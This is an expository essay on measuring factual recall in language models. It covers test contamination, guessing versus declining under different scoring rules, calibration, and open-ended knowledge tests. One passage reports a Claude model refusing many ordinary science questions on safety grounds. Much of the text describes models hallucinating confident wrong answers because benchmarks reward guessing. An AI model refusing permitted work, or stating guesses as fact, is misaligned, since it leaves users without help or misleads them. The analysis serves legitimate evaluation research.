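*Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education*, a 2026 paper on contamination, lists what can remain in training data after a developer removes every exact copy of a test: paraphrases, parts of solutions, discussions of the questions and text generated by other models. Such material can be enough to change a ranking. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) cites an experiment in which a 13-billion-parameter model matched GPT-4 on leaked tests because the standard filters missed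 questions that had been paraphrased or translated.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines near-equivalents of test questions in training data, mainly for reasoning and programming tests. Scores also rose on held-back questions from the same test. The paper concludes that recent gains reflect both better ability and more test-like training data. This effect probably matters less for factual recall. A method for solving one problem may work on the next, but knowing who played Pink doesn't help with who played Tess in *Touched by an Angel*. The form of the answer and the habit of guessing can still carry over.

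### Getting a model to recite the test

Most companies no longer publish their training text, so outsiders look for signs of contamination in what a model writes. One method is to give the model the beginning of a test question and check whether it can write the rest word for word. Wu and colleagues did this with mathematics problems. When given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters, released in 2024) completed the original problem and solved it, while Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) wrote a different problem.

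Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5 on newly generated problems that it couldn't have memorized. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the model's accuracy fell as the problems required more steps. Further training improved accuracy only with rewards for correct answers, while random rewards made the training unstable. These findings support the view that memorized problems had inflated the model's earlier results, but they don't establish the same for later Qwen models.

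*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) gives even clearer examples. After answering a question from OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, a model wrote the next test questions in their original order, with the options and correct answers. With GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the continuation included worked solutions. Questions scattered across web pages would not reveal their order in the test file, so the model almost certainly trained on a copy of the file. The paper reports that contamination had worsened sharply within a month and now affected base models, which have had only pretraining.

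Reciting the test is strong evidence that a model was trained on it, but failing to recite it is only weak evidence that the model wasn't. A model can learn to answer a question without being able to reproduce it. Instruction tuning may also stop a model from continuing past its answer, which would hide the most obvious sign of contamination.

Some developers have responded by replacing their tests. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called that programming test "increasingly contaminated" and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI had published SWE-bench Verified only 18 months earlier.

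### The suspicion about Qwen3-Max

The best-known current suspicion of contamination on a factual recall test concerns Qwen3-Max-Instruct, which Alibaba released in September 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of new models, suspects that the model's training data included material from SimpleQA Verified. The group gives its reasons only in a note linked from its page about the test, but its published scores allow a rough check.

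Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* page gives the model 49% on SimpleQA Verified. An Alibaba model from two months earlier scored 40%, and an Anthropic model from the following month scored 13%. All three score 142 or 143 on Epoch AI's general index of ability, so Qwen3-Max recalled far more facts than its general ability would suggest.

There are innocent explanations for this. Li found that factual recall depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning has improved at any given size. A very large model can therefore know many facts and still reason no better than a smaller one. A score of 49% was also achievable at the time, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.5% on the same test. Differences in how often models decline to answer should matter little here, because Epoch AI now tells every model to guess.

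Another test provides weak evidence of contamination. *Qwen 3 Max Thinking Benchmarks and Analysis* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that a later version of the model scored −34 on AA-Omniscience, a different test of factual recall, which was lower than comparable models. The evidence is weak because AA-Omniscience subtracts points for wrong answers, so a model that guesses often can score badly despite knowing a lot.

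Errors in the answer key would be a better check. Google corrected some of OpenAI's reference answers when it made SimpleQA Verified. If a model often gives the old, wrong answers, and those errors are not common elsewhere on the web, it has probably seen the old key. Another good check would be to test the model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, because a model that had memorized the test should do clearly worse on them. The published scores alone make the suspicion reasonable but do not prove it, and the 49% is not reliable evidence of how much Qwen3-Max knows.

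The best score on Epoch AI's list for SimpleQA Verified has since reached 94%, compared with 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. The questions and answers were public throughout, so the rise could reflect some leaked answers as well as better recall. Epoch AI warns that models may have trained on similar or identical questions, and it blocks automated programs from its published test logs to avoid adding to the problem.

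### Public and private questions

Test designers can guard against leaks by keeping some questions secret. If models have memorized the public questions, they should do better on those than on the secret ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared models with downloadable weights to closed models on public and private tests. The measured gap between the two groups was about half as large on the public tests as on the private ones. This would be expected if developers of open models had trained more on public test material. But the private tests were entirely different from the public ones, and some open models may have run on outside servers that made them perform worse, so contamination is only one possible cause.

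AA-Omniscience allows a cleaner comparison because the same test has both public and private questions. As of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page compares the scores of 86 models on the two parts. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower than private ones on a scale from −100 to 100.

Both figures are necessary. If leaked public questions had raised every model's score by 10 points, the correlation would still be nearly perfect, but the average difference would be about 10 points. If half the models had gained 10 points and half had lost 10, the average difference would be zero, but the correlation would be lower. Provided that the two parts are equally difficult, the figures together make it very unlikely that leaked public questions substantially raised most models' scores.

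The average and the correlation are much weaker evidence about any single model. One model could gain 17 points on the public questions and change the average over 86 models by only 0.2. It would also lower the correlation slightly, but a value of 0.991 is compatible with one such case. To check for such a gain, a reader would have to compare that model's two scores, which appear as one point on Artificial Analysis' chart.

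The comparison could also miss help that raises scores on both the public and private questions. A developer might train a model on the kinds of facts and answers that the public questions call for, and so raise its private score too. The private questions may not stay completely secret, because a tester has to send them to the company that runs the model. Version 1.1 also dropped questions that had become too easy. If some public questions had become easy because they had leaked, removing them would have hidden the leak.

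TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions have no secret questions that researchers could use to measure how much contamination contributed to PaLM's scores. Given GPT-3's results on these benchmarks, exact copies in the training data seem unlikely to have had a large effect, but PaLM was trained on different text and had three times as many parameters with which to memorize it.

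## Guessing, declining and confidence

PaLM's scores count only right answers, so a wrong answer scored the same as a blank. Every example question in its prompt came with an answer, which made "I don't know" an unlikely continuation. PaLM therefore probably attempted nearly all of the 3,610 Natural Questions items, and more than 60% of its answers failed exact match. Some of these were correct answers in an unexpected form, but many must have been false, and a reader could not have told them from the true ones by their wording. A test has to score a wrong answer differently from no answer to measure this kind of unreliability.

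### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 55 right and 5 wrong, and declines the other 40.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60 | 55 |
| Right minus wrong | 20 | 50 |
| Right minus three times wrong | −60 | 40 |
| F-score | 0.60 | 0.69 |

The F-score is the main measure in SimpleQA. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: right answers among all questions, and right answers among attempted questions. With c correct answers, i incorrect answers and a declined questions, it simplifies to

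F = c / (c + i + a/2).

For model B this gives 55/(55 + 5 + 20) = 0.69.

If A gives the same answers as B to the 60 questions B attempts, A gets 5 of the other 40 right and 35 wrong. The five lucky guesses put A ahead on accuracy, but the 35 wrong answers put it behind on the other measures.

The F-score still rewards some guessing, because a declined question counts half as much against the score as an error. A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Model B would raise its expected score with any guess that has more than a 34% chance of being right. A weaker model with an F-score of 0.28 would do so even with guesses that are wrong 85% of the time.

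### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that hallucinations begin in pretraining and persist because most tests reward guessing. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

The first part of their argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Any language model can double as a checker that accepts a statement if the model gives it a high enough probability. Kalai and colleagues test this checker on a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, and prove that

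model's error rate ≥ 2 × checker's error rate − V/E − δ,

where V and E are the numbers of valid and false statements. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of real text. For birthdays, V/E is tiny, because each person has 364 wrong dates. Pretraining also keeps δ small, since the model could otherwise predict text better by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. So if the checker can't tell true birthdays from false ones, the model will write false ones.

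For facts that follow no pattern, the proof implies a simpler rule: the model's error rate should be at least about the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much is missing from a sample. When many items appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all, so new questions will often be about people whose birthdays weren't in the training text. A model that imitates that text will still give a date, because the text usually gives one.

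The guarantee is weaker than the rule suggests, because it also subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples this is about 12 percentage points, so a share of 20% guarantees an error rate of at least about 8%. With 10,000 examples the same share guarantees nothing. Rarity also can't explain every hallucination. Models often invent references to books and articles, although most real publications appear in many places. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network is a poor way to store lists of publications.

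Hallucinations are still not inevitable in a finished product. A program could answer only the questions in its database, reply "I don't know" to all others, and never hallucinate. It would imitate its training text poorly, but training after pretraining can move a model away from imitation.

The second part of the argument is about why later training has not solved the problem. Under right-or-wrong marking, any guess with some chance of success has a higher expected score than declining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, and found that nine gave no credit for declining. In the tenth, WildBench, a model rates chat responses on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" may score lower under its instructions than a response with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they can unintentionally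 select for guessing.

Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing tests but stating a penalty in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold. If p is the chance that an answer is right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The 2025 paper prints 2 points for 75%, apparently by mistake.) In the example of 100 questions, model B beats model A at any threshold above 12.5%, which is the share of A's extra guesses that were right.

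### What happens when the instructions change

OpenAI, where three of the four researchers worked, illustrated the problem with two of its own models in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary of the paper. On SimpleQA, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. Judged by accuracy alone, o4-mini did slightly better, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

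Kalai and colleagues later ran a similar comparison with and without an instruction to guess:

| Model | Instruction | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini | None | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Always guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini | Always guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, so its lower accuracy had come from declining more often, not from knowing less. It had also declined sensibly. Without the instruction, 43% of its answers were right. The instruction made it attempt another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy across all questions rose by only 6 points, so roughly one in ten of the extra guesses was right.

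They also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations in four larger models. The model answers a question twice and declines if it judges that its two answers disagree. The table gives the results on SimpleQA, on a scale where 100 is perfect. In the last two columns, the question states that declining earns half the credit of a right answer. This creates the same incentive as a 1-point penalty for a wrong answer, and the scores shown are right answers minus wrong answers.

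| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Stated credit | Stated credit with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 46 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 18 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 22 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 14 | 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the credit for declining to answer, the check raised every score. Stating the credit also helped without the check, raising right answers minus wrong answers from 5 to 18 for GPT-5 and from 2 to 22 for Grok 4.

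Without the check, however, all four models scored below zero when the stated credit was 75% or 90%, which corresponds to a penalty of 3 or 9 points. They declined more often as the credit rose, but would have scored higher by declining every question.

### Replies to the proposal

Kalai and colleagues note that people seldom state a penalty when they ask a question. The harm from an error also varies with the subject, and a made-up acronym does less than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. A model that handles stated penalties well might still misjudge how much an error would harm someone who hasn't stated one. Three-way marking also leaves little room for replies such as "I would guess", which can be more useful than a flat statement or a refusal.

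Some models also barely respond to a penalty for wrong answers. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) reports a test of 11 models on 1,273 multiple-choice medical questions under five penalty conditions. No model declined any question, although each would have scored higher by declining all of them when the penalty was 5 or more. GPT-4o declined 4.9% of GPQA's graduate-level science questions without a penalty and 20.8% with a penalty of 100. At that penalty, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 99%.

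Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested whether models that decline more questions are following a stated confidence threshold. The main experiment used 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and questions from TriviaQA and PopQA. At a threshold of 75%, the models declined 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", they declined 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it. Without the line, one model made inconsistent decisions on up to 40% of questions, such as declining at a low threshold and answering at a higher one.

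The models might have failed because they couldn't estimate their own chances of being right, so Moon supplied the probability. For example, Moon might tell a model that a proposed answer had a 70% chance of being correct and that the model should decline if the chance was below 90%. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.04, so they were failing to apply the rule even when they were given the probability.

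These models are much smaller than the four that Kalai and colleagues tested, which did react to the threshold. Larger models can also decline too often for the threshold they are given. Moon cites a study in which GPT-4o declined 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

The results show that adding a penalty to the prompt is often not enough, so the penalty may also have to be part of training. They don't refute the claim about incentives, because developers had not selected these models for their scores under stated penalties. Moon tried training with penalties on OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. After training with two thresholds, the model did not follow other thresholds consistently. After training with four, it answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still often broke the rule.

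*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) describes a way in which such training can fail altogether. Suppose a model answers with probability σ, and the expected reward for answering is r. Training changes σ through an internal number v, where σ = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), and the push on v is proportional to

σ(1 − σ)r.

At σ = 0.5 this is 0.25r, but at σ = 0.01 it is only about 0.01r. If most answers are wrong early in training, the model learns to decline almost everything. By the time some answers would earn points, there is almost no push toward answering. Developers usually add a term that pulls a model back toward its original behavior, but its effect fades in the same way. The penalty rule is right for a test-taker who can calculate the best response, but a model in training learns only from the responses it tries.

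### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

Tests that count declined questions separately avoid part of the problem without changing the prompt. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, has 4,326 short questions that human workers wrote and that were difficult for GPT-4. Every question has at least two reference web pages, supplied by different people.

Haas and colleagues found that the questions were often repetitive and that some of the listed answers were wrong. For example, 119 questions asked when various towns in Colombia were founded. About a third of all the questions asked for a date. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions, called SimpleQA Verified:

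| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Allow only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove very similar questions | 2,664 |
| Remove questions from sites that restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 |

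Several steps in choosing questions for the new set favored those that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. This may have disadvantaged those models and closely related ones. The F-scores of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about 4 points lower on the new set than on the old one, while o4-mini's was 3 points higher.

The new instructions to the grader also explain how to mark uncertain answers. If a response expresses doubt but settles on one answer, the grader marks it right or wrong as usual. The grader counts a response as declined if it lists several possibilities without choosing one, so a model can't gain by naming every plausible candidate.

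The table shows six of the 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested. The last column is calculated from their figures. All values are percentages or percentage points.

| Model | Attempted | Right | Right among attempted | F-score | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.9 | 55.3 | 55.9 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 94.6 | 50.9 | 53.8 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 97.0 | 34.4 | 35.5 | 34.9 | −28.2 |
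| o4-mini | 96.5 | 23.0 | 23.8 | 23.4 | −50.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35.5 | 19.2 | 54.1 | 28.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.4 | 17.3 | 42.8 | 24.6 | −5.8 |

Claude Opus 4 ranks ninth of the 13 by accuracy, seventh by F-score and fourth by right minus wrong. When it answered, it was right about as often as GPT-5, but it attempted only about a third of the questions, presumably the ones that were easier for it. The similar rate therefore doesn't mean that it could have answered as many questions correctly.

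### Telling every model to guess

Epoch AI wanted its SimpleQA Verified scores to measure recall alone, so since 27 August 2026 it has ended each question with an instruction to guess. The instruction begins "This is a guessing game, not a test." Epoch AI then tells the model that wrong answers carry no penalty and asks for a single best guess. It chose this wording after trying nine instructions, as well as the question alone, on 12 models.

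When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64% of the time, compared with 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Haiku therefore could not have scored above 18%, however many of the answers it had stored. Across the models that Epoch AI retested, the instruction cut the average rate of declining from 15% to under 1%. Epoch AI then withdrew the old scores.

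This makes accuracy a fairer comparison of what models can recall. The current top score on Epoch AI's list, 94%, is of this kind. It doesn't show whether the model would admit ignorance on the remaining questions if it were free to decline.

### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, the factual test run by Artificial Analysis, is designed to measure whether a model declines to answer when it should. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

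A grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the energy content of a type of coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so "25" is partially correct. With c, p, i and a as the numbers of answers in these four groups, the two main measures are

net score = 100 × (c − i)/(c + p + i + a)

and

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a).

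The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, not among all its answers. In the earlier example, model A's rate is 100%, because it never declines, and model B's is 5/45, or 11%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question. On an earlier version of the list, Artificial Analysis gave the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

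Only three of the first 36 models had a net score above zero, so a program that always declined would have come fourth. Scores have since risen considerably. The next table combines those first results with later rankings. Artificial Analysis published the two Gemini 3 results around March 2026. The figures for wrong answers, and for Gemini 4 Carbon's right answers, are approximate calculations from the published measures.

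| Model | Ranking | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high setting | November 2025 | 39 | 49 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | March 2026 | 56 | 40 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55 | 22 | 33 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 68 | 22 | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 59 | 5 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro got slightly fewer questions right than Gemini 3 Pro, but its net score was twice as high because it gave about half as many wrong answers. The most accurate model does not always have the best net score. Around late April, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 first in accuracy, with 57%, but third in net score, with 20.

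The same was true around 1 November 2026, when Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 first in accuracy and Gemini 4 Carbon first in net score. Fable 5.1 gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions, but also about 17 more wrong ones. By these figures, Gemini 4 Carbon is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. The November rankings use version 1.1 of the test, which dropped some easy questions, so they are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

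Claude models can also decline to answer for reasons other than doubt. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused many science questions on safety grounds. It scored 93% on GPQA Diamond when another Claude model answered the refused questions, and 56% when refusals counted as failures. The Fable 5.1 results in the table also use a fallback model for refused questions.

### Calibration

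A model could decline at any threshold a user chose if it had a reliable estimate of its chance of being right. A well-calibrated weather forecaster provides a simple comparison: when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Calibration error measures how far a model departs from this. A common version groups answers by confidence and calculates

calibration error = Σ_b (n_b/n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

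where n_b is the number of answers in group b and n is the total.

Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and gets 40 right, then gives 50 answers with 60% confidence and gets 20 right. Its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 10 points in the first group and 20 in the second, so its calibration error is the average, 15 points. Another model gives 100 answers, all with 60% confidence, and also gets 60 right. Its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which questions to decline because it is the same for every answer.

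In a more extreme example from Kalai and colleagues, a model always states 0% confidence. It is perfectly calibrated if all its answers are wrong, even though it hallucinates every time, and has the worst possible calibration if they are all right, even though it never hallucinates. The researchers report that most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, but this shows only that the models' stated confidence was badly wrong.

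Pretrained models can be well calibrated in the probabilities they give to answers. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy after pretraining but not after reinforcement learning. Moon found a similar change in smaller models, where training on people's preferences between responses increased overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by an average of 9 points.

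This may be partly a problem of how the scores are scaled. According to Moon, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues, found that models trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated until the researchers adjusted a single number, the temperature. The temperature divides every token's score before the program turns the scores into probabilities. If two options differ by 2 in score, the higher-scoring one has a probability of 88%, which falls to 73% at a temperature of 2. The order of the options stays the same, so a model whose probabilities are too extreme may still hold useful information about which answers are safer.

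Kadavath and colleagues also introduced two ways to get a confidence estimate from a model. For P(True), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true, and the estimate is the probability it gives to "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", they trained an extra part of the network to estimate whether the model knows the answer before it proposes one. Chen and colleagues found that self-evaluation prompts that worked in the original models did not transfer well to the older OPT and GPT-2 models.

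### Selective answering

In selective answering, a program outside the model gives each answer a confidence score g and accepts the answer only if g is at least τ, a threshold chosen by the developer. Otherwise the program replies "I don't know" or passes the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions whose answers are accepted. Raising τ lowers coverage and, if the scores are informative, raises accuracy on the remaining answers. If model B in the earlier example is model A with such a threshold, its coverage is 60% and its accuracy on the questions it answers is 92%.

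AUROC measures the quality of the scores as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 50% and a perfect ordering gives 100%. Unlike calibration error, AUROC shows when a model has the same confidence in every answer.

Chen and colleagues trained models to judge their own answers. They left the original parameters fixed and added two small sets of new ones. They trained the first set to answer questions. The model then generated several answers to each training question, and they trained the second set to label those answers correct or wrong. The final score combines this judgment with the answer's probability, adjusted for length. In the vitamin example, OPT's wrong answer, "Vitamin C", would get a low score, and the program would reply "I don't know".

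On CoQA, a set of conversational questions about given passages, the method raised AUROC from 74.6% to 80.3%. The area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which averages accuracy over all thresholds, rose modestly, from 91.2% to 92.6%. Answering from a passage is also easier than recalling a fact.

Moon tested such a threshold on closed-book questions by adjusting P(True) to match the models' actual accuracy on marked questions, then accepting an answer only if the adjusted figure was above the stated threshold. This guarantees that coverage never rises as the threshold rises, which the models' own abstentions did not. The method clearly scored higher than letting the models reply "I abstain" at a threshold of 50%, but its advantage was uncertain at 75%.

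The adjustment in those results used marked answers from the same questions. When Moon made the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied it to PopQA, which has many more obscure subjects, the method scored lower at 75% than the simple "I abstain" instruction. An estimate that is reliable on popular trivia can therefore be unreliable on rarer facts, where models are most likely to be wrong.

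## From test scores to use outside the test

A factual test score comes from short, preselected questions whose answers can be marked. People who use language models often want something longer, such as an overview of a subject or advice about a symptom, and may not know enough to check it. A high score can mislead them because the model may have learned much less about subjects outside the test, or may have learned the facts and still give a poor answer. Researchers have studied the first problem by having models write down whatever facts they can produce, and the second mainly in medicine, where an early study used PaLM.

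### Asking for everything a model knows

In open knowledge evaluation, a model receives the name of a subject instead of a question and lists every fact it can recall. A program then checks each statement against sources. Giordano and Razniewski (2026) built one such test, BeQu, in *Beyond Questions*. They drew 10,000 subjects at random from Wikipedia's article titles, leaving out short articles and ambiguous names. For each subject, they collected the Wikipedia article and up to 20 web pages. A language model broke the article and the search snippets into short statements, about 110 per subject.

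Precision is the share of the model's statements that the sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' statements that the model's list covers. A model grader assesses both, and its results matched people's judgments on 80% of 200 statements. It confirmed 91.5% of statements taken from Wikipedia, but only 2.2% of those in which the researchers had swapped in a detail from another subject.

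Giordano and Razniewski tested 20 models on 500 of the subjects. The table shows six of them, in percent:

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.0 | 34.9 | 45.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4 | 26.4 | 40.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 25.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 55.1 | 24.6 | 34.0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 92.8 | 8.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 27.6 | 5.6 | 9.3 |

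Gemini 3 Flash has the highest F1 score, even though more than a third of its statements lack support in the sources. Gemini 3.1 Pro would be a better choice for someone who wants a short, reliable overview.

Recall on BeQu depends on how much a model writes as well as how much it has stored, so the low figures do not mean that models have stored only a third of what the sources contain. The prompt suggests 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and only 5 to 10 for less popular ones, and most Wikipedia subjects are not popular. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 11 statements per subject at its lowest reasoning setting and 23 at its highest, and its recall rose from 17.2% to 30.6%. At the lowest setting, it returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects. Asking GPT-5.4 for more facts raised its recall from 20.7% to about 27%, where it leveled off. A model can also fail to recall facts it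 has stored. Some of the web statements are off-topic, so no model could be expected to cover them all.

The precision figures are easier to interpret, and BeQu tests precision further with 100 subjects that do not exist, such as a Dresden subway and a National Archive of Future Events. The right response is an empty list. GPT-5.4 made 213 statements about 22 of these subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 made 1,944 about 43, and Llama 4 Scout made 617 about 91. An ordinary question set can't reveal this kind of error because every question has a correct answer.

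### Claims that the sources cannot settle

BeQu still starts from the researchers' list of subjects. Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, let the model choose the subjects too. They asked GPT-5 mini for an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to related subjects. The model then wrote articles on the linked subjects, and on the subjects those articles linked to, until it had produced about a million. Two open models wrote about 120,000 each from the same starting point, and only 7.3% of the subjects appeared in all three collections. Including some further sets on particular topics, the models wrote about 1.3 million articles.

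A second model checked a sample of the articles by extracting up to ten claims from each and comparing them with evidence. The program searched for evidence using only the subject's name, so that the article could not influence what it found. These are the results for GPT-5 mini. The evidence comes from Wikipedia in every row except the last, which uses a selected list of websites.

| Subjects | Supported (%) | Contradicted (%) | Undecided (%) |
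|---|---|---|---|
| One link from the start | 94.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Three links | 80.3 | 0.6 | 19.1 |
| Six links | 56.0 | 1.0 | 43.0 |
| Random sample | 68.4 | 1.2 | 30.5 |
| Subjects without a Wikipedia article | 57.6 | 0.6 | 41.8 |

Saeed and Razniewski point out that 68.4% is more than 21 points below the model's score on MMLU. But a claim may be true even if Wikipedia does not mention it, as Saeed and Razniewski (2026) acknowledge in *LLMPEDIA*, a guide to the public website. In their example, Wikipedia supported four of ten claims about the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics and left six undecided. When the program used the selected websites instead, it found support for five of those six.

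Counting all the undecided claims as true would be just as wrong. The guide argues that GPT-5 mini makes no more false claims about subjects far from the start, because the share of contradicted claims stays low. But a source can contradict a claim only if it covers the same detail, and sources cover fewer details of obscure subjects. If a subway was never built, no source gives its opening date, so a made-up date could be marked undecided. Models are also less accurate on rare facts in tests where the answers are known, so the undecided claims are probably wrong more often than the settled ones.

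If a share q of the undecided claims is true, the share of true claims in the random sample is

68.4 + 30.5q.

This gives 68.4% if none of them are true, about 84% if half are, and 98.9% if all are. The audit can't narrow this range, so the difference from MMLU is not a measured error rate. The audit does show that readers would have to trust almost a third of the claims or check them outside Wikipedia.

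### Questions with two documented answers

Most closed-book tests are also written on the assumption that sources agree. *ElephantBench*, which Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. One question is what birth date was reported for Mother Teresa, which one website gives as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. The researchers found such disagreements among web pages that a standard quality filter had removed. They kept a question only if independent, authoritative sources supported each answer, and people then reviewed it.

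A response counts as complete if it gives all the documented answers and no wrong one, and as partial if it gives only some of them. Kimi K3, the best of 32 models, gave complete responses to 52.4% of the questions and partial responses to 45.3%, and failed on 2.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each gave complete responses to about 50%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged 5.5%. On an ordinary test with one listed answer, a partial response would get either full credit or none, depending on which answer the test designer had found.

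Pan and colleagues interpret partial responses as incomplete memory. They found that models gave both accounts more often when more documents supported the less common one. This fits their interpretation, but it would also happen if the models had stored both dates and gave the second only when it seemed credible. The example question uses the singular "birth date", and many people would answer it with one date even if they had seen another. The 52.4% is therefore better evidence of how often a model's answer includes a disagreement than of how often the model has stored one. Whether the model lacks the second date or omits it, a reader who needs to know that the date is disputed won't learn that from the answer.

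### Flan-PaLM on the medical licensing exam

In *Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge*, Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2022) made the most thorough early comparison of a test score with the quality of longer answers, using PaLM and Flan-PaLM. They tested both models on MedQA, which has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One question describes a man with stiff limbs, a tremor and a shuffling walk who improves after taking an antiviral drug, and asks which drug it was. The answer is amantadine, an antiviral that also treats Parkinson's disease. Levodopa treats Parkinson's too, but it is not an antiviral.

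Clinicians helped choose five demonstrations for the prompt. The researchers also tested chain-of-thought prompts, which include written reasoning, with and without a vote over 11 answers.

| Model (540 billion parameters) and prompt | MedQA, four options (%) |
|---|---|
| PaLM, five demonstrations | 58.9 |
| Flan-PaLM, five demonstrations | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM, with written reasoning | 60.3 |
| Flan-PaLM, with reasoning and a vote over 11 answers | 67.6 |

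The best earlier model had scored 50.3%. PaLM, which had no special medical training, scored nearly as high as Flan-PaLM did with plain demonstrations. The 8-billion-parameter PaLM scored 25.7%, about what it would get by guessing. With the correction for lucky guesses used earlier for MMLU, a score of 67.6% corresponds to knowing about 57% of the answers. On a version with five options, Flan-PaLM scored 62.0%, which corresponds to about 53%.

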